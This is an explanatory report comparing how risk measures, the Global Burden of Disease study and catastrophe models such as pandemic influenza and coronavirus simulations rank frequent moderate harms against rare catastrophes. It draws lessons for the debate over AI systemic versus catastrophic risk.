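# How public health, disaster policy and insurance rank frequent moderate harms against rare catastrophes, and what this implies for AI risk

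## How risks of different frequency are put on one scale

Public health, disaster policy and insurance all compare harms that differ in how often they occur. Road accidents and common diseases each kill roughly the same number of people every year. A severe influenza pandemic may not occur for a generation and then kill more people in months than many yearly harms do in decades. A government with a limited budget must decide whether to spend first on a harm that kills some people every year or on one that may kill very many people once. *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2018) compares Ebola outbreaks with a severe influenza pandemic. The Ebola outbreak of 2013–2016 in western Africa led to about 11,300 deaths. A severe influenza pandemic might kill 2,500 times as many people, but it is much less likely in any given year than an Ebola outbreak.

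The same dispute has arisen over AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that if AI develops as earlier technologies did, broad social harms such as entrenched bias and job loss become "far more important" than catastrophes. A reply, *AI is not normal technology*, describes biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk.

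### The measures

*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, a definition most fields would accept. It does not specify how to combine the two, and methods differ on this. Severity also needs a unit, such as deaths, money or the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness.

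An invented river town will illustrate the main measures. Suppose that out of every 1,000 years, the town has no flood loss in 900, loses $1 million in each of 90, $20 million in each of 9, and $200 million in 1. These are long-run proportions, and the years can come in any order.

The *expected annual loss* is each possible event's yearly probability times its loss, summed over all events. The town's losses over the 1,000 years total $470 million, so its expected annual loss is $470,000. This is a long-run average, and no single year brings a loss of that size. Fan and colleagues note that actuaries use calculations of this type to set premiums.

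The *return period* of an event is one divided by the yearly probability of an event at least that severe. The town has a loss of $20 million or more in 10 years out of 1,000, which is a yearly probability of 1% and a return period of 100 years. The return period is an average interval, so 100-year floods can happen in consecutive years, and the chance of at least one in any given century is about 63%.

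An *exceedance curve* gives, for each size of loss, the yearly probability of a larger one. The town has a 10% chance each year of losing anything, a 1% chance of losing more than $1 million and a 0.1% chance of losing more than $20 million. The area under this curve equals the expected annual loss. The first $1 million of loss contributes 10% of $1 million, or $100,000; the next $19 million contributes 1% of $19 million, or $190,000; and the last $180 million contributes 0.1% of $180 million, or $180,000. The total is $470,000, as before. An analyst who has few events to count can therefore fit a curve to them and calculate the expected annual loss from the area under it, as Fan and colleagues do for influenza.

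A loss distribution has a *heavy tail* when a few extreme events account for much of the average. The town's ten worst years in 1,000 produce $380 million of the $470 million in losses, or 81%. Short records are therefore unreliable and usually understate the average loss. A 30-year record has about a 74% chance of containing no loss above $1 million. The expected annual loss estimated from such records would be about $91,000, less than a fifth of the true figure, and most people who kept them would conclude that floods were a minor problem.

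Two other measures cover only bad years. *Value at risk* is the smallest loss that is exceeded in no more than a stated share of years. With the share at 0.5%, or one year in 200, the town's value at risk is $20 million. EU insurers have to hold capital on this basis. The rule in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, from the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, sets the requirement using value at risk at a 99.5% confidence level over one year. Value at risk is the threshold where the worst years begin, so it doesn't reflect how bad they get. If the town's worst flood cost $2 billion instead of $200 million, its value at risk would still be $20 million.

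*Expected shortfall*, also called tail value at risk, is the average loss over a stated percentage of years, such as the worst 0.5%. The town's worst five years in 1,000 are one year at $200 million and four at $20 million, an average of $56 million. If the $2 billion flood replaced the $200 million loss, the average would be $416 million. International banking rules published by the Bank for International Settlements now require banks to compute this measure for trading losses at the 97.5th percentile, meaning over the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

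### Two hazards with the same average

The choice among these measures can by itself decide how hazards rank. In an invented example, hazard A kills 1,000 people every year, while hazard B has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000,000 people and otherwise kills nobody. Both average 1,000 deaths a year.

| Measure (deaths in a year) | Hazard A | Hazard B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither |
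| Median year | 1,000 | 0 | A |
| Value at risk, 1 year in 200 | 1,000 | 0 | A |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.5% of years | 1,000 | 200,000 | B |

In the median year, the middle one when years are ranked by deaths, A kills 1,000 people and B kills none. The 1-in-200-year loss also ranks A higher, because it leaves out the worst five years in 1,000, and B occurs in only one. Expected shortfall ranks B higher because it averages those five years. For B, one has 1,000,000 deaths and four have none, so the average is 200,000.

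The result of that last measure depends on its exact wording. The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, part of the international standards for banks, describes expected shortfall as the average of losses that exceed the value at risk. Taken literally, this gives 1,000,000 for B, since B's value at risk is 0 and its only loss above 0 is the full million. The figure of 200,000 is the average over the worst 0.5% of all years, including the years in which nothing happened. The two definitions agree when losses vary smoothly, but they differ for a hazard that either does not happen or happens in full, and many rare catastrophes are roughly of that type.

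Changing the percentage does little to settle whether A or B ranks higher. B has the larger expected shortfall at every share of years below 100%, while A has the larger value at risk at every confidence level below 99.9%. Just above that level, B's value at risk jumps from 0 to 1,000,000. The ranking also depends on how hazards are grouped. Ten independent hazards identical to B each have a 1-in-200-year loss of 0, but together they have about a 1% chance per year of killing at least a million people, so their combined 1-in-200-year loss is 1,000,000. An agency that lists ten dangerous pathogens separately could therefore place all of them at the bottom of its table, while an agency that lists "pandemics" as one entry could place it at the top.

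Over 50 years, A kills 50,000 people, while B has about a 4.9% chance of occurring. An official who pays for protection against B will therefore most likely retire without having seen it needed. Nobody can obtain B's probability by counting past events, because about 95% of 50-year records would contain none and would look exactly like the records of a hazard that does not exist. If the true probability were 1 in 300 a year, B's expected annual loss would be about 3,300 deaths, and if it were 1 in 3,000, about 330. Neither figure equals A's 1,000 deaths a year, and 50 years of observation would rarely show which probability was correct.

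The probability of a rare catastrophe therefore has to come from something other than a short local record. Narayanan and Kapoor say a probability estimate can rest on a reference class of similar past events, as in pricing car insurance, or on a precise model of the process, as in poker. They argue that AI risk has neither, which is partly why they reject expected-value rankings of AI policy. Their objection is weaker for rare hazards that have centuries of records or well-understood physics behind them. But it does identify the probability as the weakest input to an expected annual loss. The figure for B looks the same whether its probability comes from a long record or from one expert's judgment.

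The tie also depends on a value judgment, because expected annual loss treats 1,000,000 deaths in one year as exactly as bad as 1,000 deaths in each of 1,000 years. Someone who thinks the single event is worse, perhaps because it would also destroy the institutions a society needs to recover, can accept every number in the table and still rank B first.

### Three meanings of "systemic"

The AI dispute has a further source of confusion, which is that its central adjective has at least three meanings.

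Narayanan and Kapoor use "systemic" for large-scale social harms that are less than catastrophic and extend beyond the immediate effects of any one AI system. Their examples include entrenched discrimination, mass job loss in particular occupations, rising inequality, concentration of power, loss of social trust and mass surveillance. The rest of this report uses "systemic AI harms" in this sense.

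Insurers use "systemic" more narrowly, to mean losses that occur together. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. The expected annual loss is $10 million whether or not the claims are connected. If the claims are independent, the 1-in-200-year loss is about $19 million. If one shared cause triggers all of them or none, the 1-in-200-year loss is $1 billion. In Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the broker Aon, applies this reasoning to AI. He thinks the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's faulty AI agent, but not an upstream failure that produced a thousand losses at once, which he calls a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports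 that the reinsurance broker has a similar concern about flaws in widely used models. A fault that disrupts a thousand firms on one afternoon is systemic in this sense even if society recovers within a week, while a slow decline in public trust might not be, because it might never produce an insurance claim.

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk differently, as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the chain of firms that build on the models. According to European Commission guidance, the law presumes that a model has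 high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

This legal category covers the harms that concern both sides of the dispute. The Act's *Recital 110*, an explanatory paragraph, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of control in the same sentence as harmful bias, discrimination and disinformation. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice focuses more on catastrophic risks. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, names four risks that the Code requires developers of the most advanced models to assess in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Other writers call much of that list catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, or misalignment,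 in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which adopts the EU definition, draws 13 categories of risk from 86 papers, and these include both structural discrimination and loss of control.

The claim that "systemic risks" deserve priority over catastrophic ones is therefore coherent under Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of the term but close to meaningless under the EU's. Citing the AI Act for or against it confuses the two definitions.

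### The size of a risk and the value of the next unit of money

Every measure above describes how large a risk is. A budget holder also needs to know what the next unit of money would achieve. Fan and colleagues distinguish between "loss", which is the harm a pandemic does in income or lives, and "costs", which are what people spend to prepare for it or recover from it.

Hazards A and B have the same expected annual loss, but the same spending may prevent more deaths from one than from the other. Suppose $10 million a year would reduce A's deaths by 2%, saving 20 lives a year. Suppose the same sum, spent on early detection, would lower B's yearly probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,250. B's expected deaths would fall from 1,000 to 800 a year, ten times the reduction for A. If nobody knows how to make B less likely or less deadly, the money should go to A or to research on B. Returns also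 tend to fall as spending grows, because the cheapest measures usually come first, so it can make sense to divide a budget between two hazards even when one is clearly larger.

Fan and colleagues find that extreme events cause most of the expected loss from influenza pandemics, and they conclude that preparedness should concentrate on influenza and on a severe scenario. Their finding is a good reason to look for ways to prepare for a severe pandemic. But they do not estimate how many lives such preparation would save per dollar, so the finding does not establish that it would save more than preparation for a moderate pandemic.

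According to PreventionWeb's *Intensive and extensive risk*, a page from the United Nations disaster-reduction office, governments usually do better to reduce the risk from frequent, low-severity disasters than to insure against it. For rare, high-severity disasters, buying insurance up to a limit is normally more cost-effective than investing in reducing the risk. PreventionWeb gives no figures for this rule of thumb, which concerns financial loss. Insurance can pay to rebuild a port but can't prevent the deaths hazard B would cause, so the rule applies poorly to risks whose main harm is loss of life.

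PreventionWeb also notes that spending on one layer of risk can change another. Protecting a floodplain against a 1-in-20-year flood may encourage people to build there, which increases the loss when a 1-in-200-year flood arrives. The return on the defence against the smaller flood then has to account for that extra damage.

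## How the Global Burden of Disease study counts epidemics and disasters

Budget decisions in public health often begin with a ranking of what harms people now. The best-known ranking comes from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), led by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. Since the early 1990s, its researchers have estimated how much healthy life people lose each year to each disease and type of injury. *Global incidence, prevalence, years lived with disability (YLDs), disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs)* (2024), by the GBD 2021 Diseases and Injuries Collaborators, covers 371 causes in 204 countries and territories. It draws on 100,983 data sources, including death registers, household surveys and hospital records.

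The study is designed to make different causes of health loss comparable. It assigns each death to a single cause, from a list that the researchers intend to be complete and free of overlap, so the losses from malaria, road accidents and depression can be added together without double counting. The GBD 2021 collaborators want governments to use the results to set priorities and allocate money. The paper on the following round, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), describes its findings as "a global audit of the state of world health". An audit records losses that have already occurred, so it is hard to use for ranking a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

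### How a DALY is computed

The DALYs from a cause in a given year are the sum of two parts:

- Years of life lost: the number of deaths at each age, multiplied by the standard life expectancy remaining at that age.
- Years lived with disability: the number of people living with each consequence of the disease, multiplied by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (a loss equivalent to death).

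Suppose an infection kills 1,000 people in a year, each with 40 years of standard life expectancy left, causing 40,000 years of life lost. Suppose also that 200,000 people live with a chronic back condition that year, and its disability weight is 0.2. They lose 40,000 years to disability. Each cause accounts for 40,000 DALYs, so the two rank equally.

However, the two figures cover different periods. Each death from the infection adds all 40 lost years to the total for the year of death, while the back condition's figure covers a single year of illness. If the infection disappears and nobody recovers from the back condition, next year's figures will be 0 for the infection and 40,000 for the back condition. A deadly epidemic therefore produces a brief spike, with decades of lost life counted in one or two annual totals.

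These formulas contain several value judgments. The standard life expectancy is the same for everyone. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025), by the GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, explains that it comes from the lowest death rate found in any country at each age. A death at 30 therefore counts for as many lost years in a poor country as in a rich one, even if the person in the poor country would probably have died sooner of something else. The disability weights come from surveys that ask people which of two described individuals is healthier, so they reflect loss of health, not income or happiness. For people with several conditions, the researchers multiply the fractions of health that each condition leaves. Someone with conditions weighted 0.2 and 0.1 loses 0.28 of a year, not 0.3, because the second condition reduces only the health left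 by the first.

Earlier rounds also weighted years of life by age and discounted future years. Age-weighting gave the most value to years lived in young adulthood, so a year at age 25 counted about two and a half times as much as a year at 75. Discounting reduced the value of healthy years by 3% for each year further in the future. With discounting alone, the loss of 40 years counts as about 23, and the loss of 80 years as about 30. The death of a newborn with 80 years left therefore counts about 1.3 times as much as the death of someone with 40 years left, instead of twice as much. The 2010 round, published in 2012, dropped both methods, and a year of healthy life now counts the same whoever loses it and whenever they would have lived it.

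Like expected annual loss, the measure has never included catastrophe aversion, meaning extra weight for many deaths in a single event. It also leaves out losses other than health, such as the collapse of an economy or government.

### How the study handles sudden events

Death rates from most causes change slowly, so the researchers model them as trends. For 214 of the 292 causes of death in the 2023 round, they used the Cause of Death Ensemble model, which tests many statistical models against data not used to fit them, then combines the results. This works well for heart disease, whose death rate changes little from year to year, but it would work badly for earthquakes.

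The researchers therefore estimate wars, famines, natural disasters and sudden epidemics separately, as "fatal discontinuities". Imagine a country where 50,000 people die in a normal year and an earthquake kills another 20,000 in the third year of a five-year period. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the underlying death rates without the earthquake deaths. This gives 50,000 deaths in each of the five years.
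2. Estimate the earthquake deaths separately, from death registers or from databases that record disasters and conflicts.
3. Add those deaths to the country and year in which they occurred, under the appropriate cause. The third year now has 70,000 deaths and the other four still have 50,000.

A smooth curve through the raw totals would have spread the earthquake deaths over all five years, at worst giving 54,000 deaths in every year. It would have added deaths to the four years without an earthquake and left out most of the deaths in the year it struck. Estimating earthquake deaths separately avoids both errors, but it also means that a disaster doesn't affect the estimates for the years around it. The estimate for a year without an earthquake is the same whether the country lies on an active fault or far from one.

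The quality of the second step depends on how well a country records deaths. Abajobir, Abbafati and colleagues (2017), in *Global, regional, and national age-sex specific mortality for 264 causes of death*, found that 27 countries had neither death registration data nor verbal autopsies, which are interviews with relatives about how a person died. A war or famine in such a country can kill many people without anyone recording the deaths, so the size of the spike may be very uncertain.

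The spikes are visible even in worldwide totals. The 2023 round's graph of DALYs from injuries has a bump in 1994, which the researchers attribute largely to the genocide in Rwanda. A pandemic can cause a similar spike in a single country's figures. Deaths in Iran rose 39%, from 378,000 in 2019 to 527,000 in 2020, and had fallen to 365,000 by 2023, according to *Burden of 292 causes of death and life expectancy decomposition in Iran*.

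COVID-19 deaths were harder to separate from the trend than earthquake deaths, because death certificates often gave another cause. The 2023 round corrects for this. An algorithm first searched for causes whose recorded deaths rose unusually in 2020–22. The researchers then checked whether each rise tracked the local COVID-19 death rate. If it did, they estimated how many deaths that cause would have produced without the pandemic by averaging two figures, one from the 2015–19 trend and one from a global pattern in deaths from causes other than COVID-19. They subtracted this estimate from the recorded deaths and moved part of the excess to COVID-19. The share they moved depended on how closely the cause's death rate tracked the COVID-19 death rate. If a country recorded 13,000 pneumonia deaths against an expected 10,000, and the researchers attributed 80% of the excess to COVID-19, they would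 move 2,400 deaths.

In both procedures, analysts must decide what a normal year would have looked like before they can measure the effect of the shock. This gives a good account of a past event but does not require them to estimate how often such events happen.

### COVID-19 in the rankings

The COVID-19 pandemic was large enough to change the study's global totals. In the 2021 round, global DALYs rose from 2.63 billion in 2010 to 2.88 billion in 2021. Much of that increase came from a larger and older population. The DALY rate, adjusted for age and population size, fell by 14.2% between 2010 and 2019, then rose to 4.1% above its 2019 level in 2020 and 7.2% above it in 2021. That rise reversed a little under half of the improvement since 2010.

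COVID-19 caused 212.0 million DALYs worldwide in 2021, about 7% of the total and more than any other cause. Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart, came second with 188.3 million. Disorders of newborn babies caused 186.3 million and stroke 160.4 million.

By 2023 COVID-19 had dropped out of the top 25 causes of DALYs. Self-harm, in 25th place, accounted for 35.2 million DALYs, so COVID-19 must have caused fewer. COVID-19 ranked higher by age-standardised death rate. The GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators place it first in 2021 and 20th in 2023. DALYs give less weight to deaths late in life, when COVID-19 was most dangerous, and they include conditions such as low back pain that disable many people and kill almost nobody.

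The 2023 round also compares the leading causes in four selected years, and COVID-19 is not in the top 25 in any of them.

| Rank by global DALYs | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| HIV/AIDS | 33 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
| Measles | 6 | 10 | 28 | 55 |
| COVID-19 | None | None | None | Outside top 25 |

Heart disease's position in any of these years is a fair guide to its position in the others. HIV/AIDS moved much more, but it rose over years, so a health ministry following the figures would have had time to respond before the epidemic peaked. COVID-19 went from no burden to first place in about two years. A ministry that waited for it to appear in the rankings would have started preparing after most of the avoidable harm had begun.

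Measles fell from sixth place to 55th in a period when vaccination prevented a very large number of deaths. Its low rank in 2023 reflects the harm that remains under present levels of protection and is not a reason to stop vaccinating. A rare catastrophe could also rank low either because existing precautions work or because it has not happened yet, and readers cannot tell from the table which explanation applies.

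### A hazard with no recorded losses

A hazard that did not occur during the study period has no measured burden. The 2019 round covered 369 diseases and injuries but had no entry for COVID-19, which had killed more than a million people by the time the results appeared in October 2020. Abajobir and colleagues mentioned Ebola and Zika as recent health emergencies in their 2017 paper, but their rankings of lost life could not include a virus that nobody had yet encountered. Any tally of recorded events, including counts of AI incidents, also omits harms that have not yet occurred.

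The study's uncertainty intervals do not solve this. The interval for COVID-19 in 2021, from 198.0 million to 234.5 million DALYs, reflects uncertainty about how much harm occurred that year. It does not cover how much harm might have occurred, or the chance of another pandemic in 2022. Before the virus emerged, its burden was zero, with no uncertainty interval.

Averaging over more years helps only a little. Spread over the 34 years that the 2023 round covers (1990 to 2023), the pandemic's 212 million DALYs in 2021 come to about 6.2 million a year, close to the 2023 figure for typhoid and paratyphoid fever, which ranked 81st. This average is too low because it omits the pandemic's other years, but including them would not fix the main weakness. As with hazard B in the previous section, the average depends too heavily on whether a rare event falls within the period, which contains only one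 pandemic of this type. If the series had ended in 2019, the average would have been zero. If it had included a second such pandemic, the average would have been roughly twice as high as it is now.

Defenders of the study can fairly reply that it measures health loss that has already occurred and was never designed to forecast shocks. For most causes, past loss is also a good guide to expected loss. Heart disease, stroke and disorders of newborns were among the leading causes every year from 2010 to 2021, and a government that planned for them using the previous year's figures would rarely have been far wrong. Ranking causes by recorded DALYs is therefore a sensible way to compare frequent moderate harms.

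The reply is less convincing when people use the same table to compare a frequent harm with a rare catastrophe. The researchers present their list of causes as exhaustive and as a guide to allocating resources, so a reader could easily assume that a hazard missing from the list is small. The researchers do not draw that conclusion, and the GBD 2021 collaborators recommend that governments prioritise pandemic preparedness alongside reducing existing diseases. That seems right, but governments cannot work out how much to spend on preparedness from the DALY figures, because the amount depends on the probability and severity of the next pandemic.

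GBD researchers also publish forecasts of disease burden, which face the same difficulty. Simply extending the underlying trends in death rates cannot produce a new pandemic, because the method removes such events from those trends. A forecast will include a pandemic only if the forecasters add one, and they would have to take its frequency and severity from evidence outside the annual burden figures.

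## Estimating the yearly cost of pandemics that have not happened

The Global Burden of Disease study recorded no burden from COVID-19 until people had died of it. A government that wants to budget for the next pandemic needs an estimate in advance, and two research teams have each produced one using methods from catastrophe insurance. Fan and colleagues estimated about 720,000 expected deaths a year from pandemic influenza. A later team estimated 2.5 million a year from pandemics of influenza and coronaviruses combined. Both averages come almost entirely from rare events that kill many millions.

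### The influenza curve

At least a dozen influenza pandemics have occurred since 1700. In a longer chapter on their method, Fan and colleagues list seven with usable estimates of deaths. Six of these killed between 3 and 8 people per 10,000 worldwide. The other, in 1918–1920, killed 20 million to 50 million people, or 110 to 270 per 10,000. At the world's 2015 population, one death per 10,000 people means 735,000 deaths.

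The seven death rates, applied to the 2015 population and averaged over 300 years, give between 360,000 and 750,000 deaths a year. The 1918 pandemic accounts for most of that average, which falls to about 87,000 without it. The historical record cannot show whether to expect a pandemic that deadly once in 100 years or once in 1,000.

Fan and colleagues treat moderate and severe pandemics separately. For moderate ones, which kill fewer than 10 people per 10,000, they assume two per century with an average of 2.5 deaths per 10,000, or about 37,000 expected deaths a year. For severe ones, which would have killed more than about 7 million people in 2015, they use results from AIR Worldwide, a firm that models catastrophes for insurers. They could fit a curve only to American death rates, so they scaled it up to the world using AIR's estimates of how much worse a pandemic would be in poorer countries.

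The result is an exceedance curve, in which r(s) is the yearly probability of a pandemic that kills more than s people per 10,000:

r(s) = [1 + m(1 − f)s]^(−[1 + 1/(1 − f)])

Here 1/m is the average yearly death rate and f sets the weight of the tail, with lower values giving a heavier one. The fit gave m = 1.8 and f = −2, so the curve for the United States is:

r(s) = (1 + 5.4s)^(−4/3)

Among the most severe pandemics, one that is twice as deadly is only about 2.5 times less likely. Fan and colleagues compare this pattern with an exponential curve, on which each additional death per 10,000 people lowers the probability by the same proportion. They calibrated both curves to give severe pandemics the same total weight.

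| US deaths per 10,000 | Return period from AIR | Heavy-tailed curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Not given | 63 years | 10 years |
| 8.8 (similar to 1918) | 100–200 years | 175 years | 150 years |
| 30 (perhaps 100 million deaths worldwide) | 1,000 years | 875 years | 27 million years |

The curves nearly agree about a pandemic like that of 1918, but at the most extreme level they differ by a factor of about 30,000. The choice of formula alone could determine whether a government plans for 100 million deaths or ignores the possibility. AIR's 1,000-year figure supports the heavy-tailed curve, although that figure comes from a model and is not an observed frequency.

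### Why large pandemics account for 95% of the expected cost

*The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk*, an earlier working paper by Fan, Jamison and Summers (2016), reports that about 95% of the expected cost comes from pandemics that would kill more than 7 million people. The curve alone does not produce this figure. If a single curve of this shape described every pandemic worldwide, with the study's overall average of 0.98 deaths per 10,000 a year, pandemics above 7 million deaths would account for only about 42% of expected deaths.

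The gap comes from the two-step method. At low death rates the curve implies far too many pandemics, including one about every 12 years that kills more than 1 American in 10,000. Fan and colleagues therefore replace that part of the curve with their historical assumption for moderate pandemics, which contributes only 0.05 deaths per 10,000 a year. Severe pandemics contribute the other 0.93, or 95% of the 0.98 total.

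The 95% figure therefore depends on the death rate assumed for moderate pandemics, which looks low. The assumed average of 2.5 deaths per 10,000 is below the rate of every pandemic in the paper's historical table, where the six moderate pandemics average about 6 per 10,000. Better medical care might justify a lower number today. But even with the historical average, severe pandemics would account for about 89% of expected deaths, so the main finding holds.

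A larger problem is that the chapter's calculation of the severe part omits some deaths. It uses the area under the curve beyond 4 deaths per 10,000, which it treats as the American equivalent of 10 per 10,000 worldwide. That area counts only the deaths above the threshold, so a pandemic that kills 10 Americans per 10,000 adds only 6 to the calculation. The chapter also rounds the area to 0.18, when the exact value is nearer 0.20. Correcting both errors raises the American figure to about 0.26 and, with the same scaling to other countries, raises expected deaths worldwide from 720,000 to about 1 million a year, the top of the range of 430,000 to 1 million that Fan and colleagues consider reasonable.

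### Putting a price on the deaths

To put a dollar value on deaths, Fan and colleagues use studies of how much income people will give up to avoid a small risk of dying. In high-income countries they value an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of death at 1.6% of average yearly income. With an average income of $41,000, that is $656 per person, or about $6.6 million for each expected death. In low-income countries they use 0.7% of an average income of $780, which gives about $55,000 per expected death. They also give more weight to the deaths of younger people, who lose more years of life.

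| Country income group | Expected deaths a year | Share of deaths | Expected loss a year | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 125,000 | 17% | $7 billion | 1% |
| Lower-middle | 390,000 | 54% | $100 billion | 21% |
| Upper-middle | 180,000 | 25% | $200 billion | 41% |
| High | 28,000 | 4% | $180 billion | 37% |

An expected death in a high-income country counts about 120 times as much as one in a low-income country. The Global Burden of Disease study does nearly the opposite, using one standard life expectancy for everyone. High-income countries rank second of the four groups by monetary loss but last by deaths. Dividing each group's loss by its income changes the order again, with lower-middle-income countries losing the most, at 1.6% of income, and high-income countries the least, at about 0.3%.

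The 2018 article gives the total as about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of world income, and presents it as covering both lost lives and lost income. The 2016 paper gives $490 billion for the deaths alone and another $80 billion for lost income, for a total of $570 billion, or 0.7% of world income. The 2018 total therefore seems to cover the deaths but little or no lost income.

All three publications compare the cost of pandemics with that of climate change, and the comparison depends on how deaths are valued. Fan and colleagues note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated the losses from 2.5°C of warming at 0.2% to 2% of world income, which puts pandemic influenza towards the lower end of the same range. But most climate estimates leave out the value people place on staying alive. If only lost income is counted, the pandemic figure is about 0.1% of world income, which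 is below the climate range. Fan and colleagues reply that including deaths might change the climate figures little, because warming is slow enough for people to adapt. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because they do not calculate how much deaths would add.

### Simulating 100,000 versions of next year

Instead of fitting a curve, researchers can simulate pandemics. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) does this for influenza and new coronaviruses. The team later published a chapter of the same title in the fourth edition of *Disease Control Priorities*, a reference work on health spending. Most of the team have worked at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that keeps much of the model's code and data private, so outside researchers cannot rerun it.

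Each simulated outbreak starts with one infected person, in a location drawn from maps of where animal viruses are likely to infect people. The model then simulates the spread day by day through thousands of local populations connected by air travel and commuting. Governments respond after a delay that depends on how well prepared they are, and a vaccine may become available. The properties of each virus are drawn at random from ranges based on past outbreaks. For influenza, the share of cases that end in death ranges from 0.017% to 29%, though extreme values are rare.

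Two of the simulated outbreaks show why such a process produces a heavy tail: modest differences in several inputs can combine into a very large difference in the result. In one, each infected person initially infects 1.68 others, 1.74% of cases are fatal and 12 million people die. In the other, each initially infects 1.72 others, 4.54% of cases are fatal and 83 million die. The initial rates of spread are almost the same, but control measures bring the number infected by each case just below 1 in the milder outbreak, while it remains just above 1 in the deadlier one, and the deadlier outbreak infects 2.6 times as many people. Its fatality rate is also 2.6 times as high, so it kills nearly seven times as many.

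Madhav and colleagues assembled the outbreaks into a catalogue of 100,000 simulated years, each a possible version of next year. On average across the catalogue, respiratory pandemics kill 2.5 million people a year, with influenza causing about 1.6 million of those deaths and coronaviruses about 890,000.

| Deaths in the outbreak | Share of simulated outbreaks | Share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
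| Under 8 million | 95.5% | 3% |
| 8–50 million | 3.1% | 29% |
| 50–100 million | 0.8% | 23% |
| 100–200 million | 0.5% | 27% |
| Over 200 million | 0.1% | 18% |

Outbreaks with more than 8 million deaths account for about 97% of the expected total, close to the 95% that Fan and colleagues found for influenza pandemics with more than 7 million. The two studies are not fully independent, because Madhav wrote the description of AIR's influenza model that Fan and colleagues relied on, and Dean Jamison is an author of both.

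A separate catalogue covers Ebola, Marburg and Nipah viruses. These kill a much larger share of the people they infect than respiratory pandemics do, but they spread less easily. Their expected toll is about 26,000 deaths a year, roughly 1% of the expected toll from respiratory pandemics.

Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3%, or one every 33 to 50 years on average. They cite this as evidence against calling COVID-19 a "once in a century" event. The 2–3% comes from a version of the catalogue that allows for under-reporting, so it refers to reported deaths, of which COVID-19 had caused about 6.5 million by the end of 2022. The 2.5 million average comes from a version that counts all direct deaths. By that count COVID-19 had killed perhaps 11 or 12 million people by the end of 2021, and the catalogue gives a pandemic of that size a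 yearly chance of about 4%. The 4% figure is therefore the right one for comparing COVID-19 with the 2.5 million average.

### Why the estimate more than tripled

Coronaviruses, which Fan and colleagues did not consider, account for about half of the increase from 720,000 to 2.5 million expected deaths a year, adding about 890,000. The rest comes from influenza, whose expected toll more than doubled from 720,000 to 1.6 million. Population growth between the two reference years, 2015 and 2020, would raise the original figure by only about 6%. Madhav and colleagues mention new data and an allowance for under-reported deaths, but they do not show how much each change contributed.

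The estimated frequency of severe pandemics rose more than their estimated severity. Fan and colleagues put the yearly probability of a severe pandemic at 1.6%. Madhav and colleagues put the yearly probability of one that kills more than 8 million people at 4.5%, which is 2.8 times as high. The average death toll of such a pandemic is about 43 million in the older study and about 54 million in the newer one, which is 1.3 times as high. Together, these two changes account for almost the whole increase.

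As pandemics become rarer, deaths rise less steeply in the newer estimate than in the far tail of the older one. In the newer estimate's simulations, a 1-in-100-year pandemic kills 68 million people and a 1-in-1,000-year pandemic kills 220 million, a little more than three times as many. In the far tail of the older curve, the same tenfold fall in probability comes with a more than fivefold rise in deaths. The two methods therefore differ on the shape of the tail as well as on how often large pandemics happen.

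These changes should reduce confidence in the stated ranges. Fan and colleagues judged their estimate to be uncertain by 40% in either direction. The new figure for influenza alone is 60% above the top of that range. Fan and colleagues also mentioned an earlier model by Madhav's team that gave substantially fewer deaths than 720,000. No influenza pandemic occurred between that model and the 2023 one, so the increase for influenza came from changes in data and modelling choices.

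Madhav and colleagues give no confidence interval for the 2.5 million average because the one they could calculate would be misleadingly narrow. It would reflect only chance differences between samples of simulated years, and not the larger uncertainties in the model's structure and inputs. They describe their total as a lower bound. It excludes bacteria, mosquito-borne diseases, viruses unknown to science, laboratory accidents, deliberate releases, and deaths that continue after a pandemic virus becomes seasonal, so a complete estimate could be considerably higher. The model also assumes that people would behave in an extreme pandemic as they did in past ones. Deaths could be lower than simulated if the response were much stronger, or far higher if society collapsed.

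### How unstable the average is

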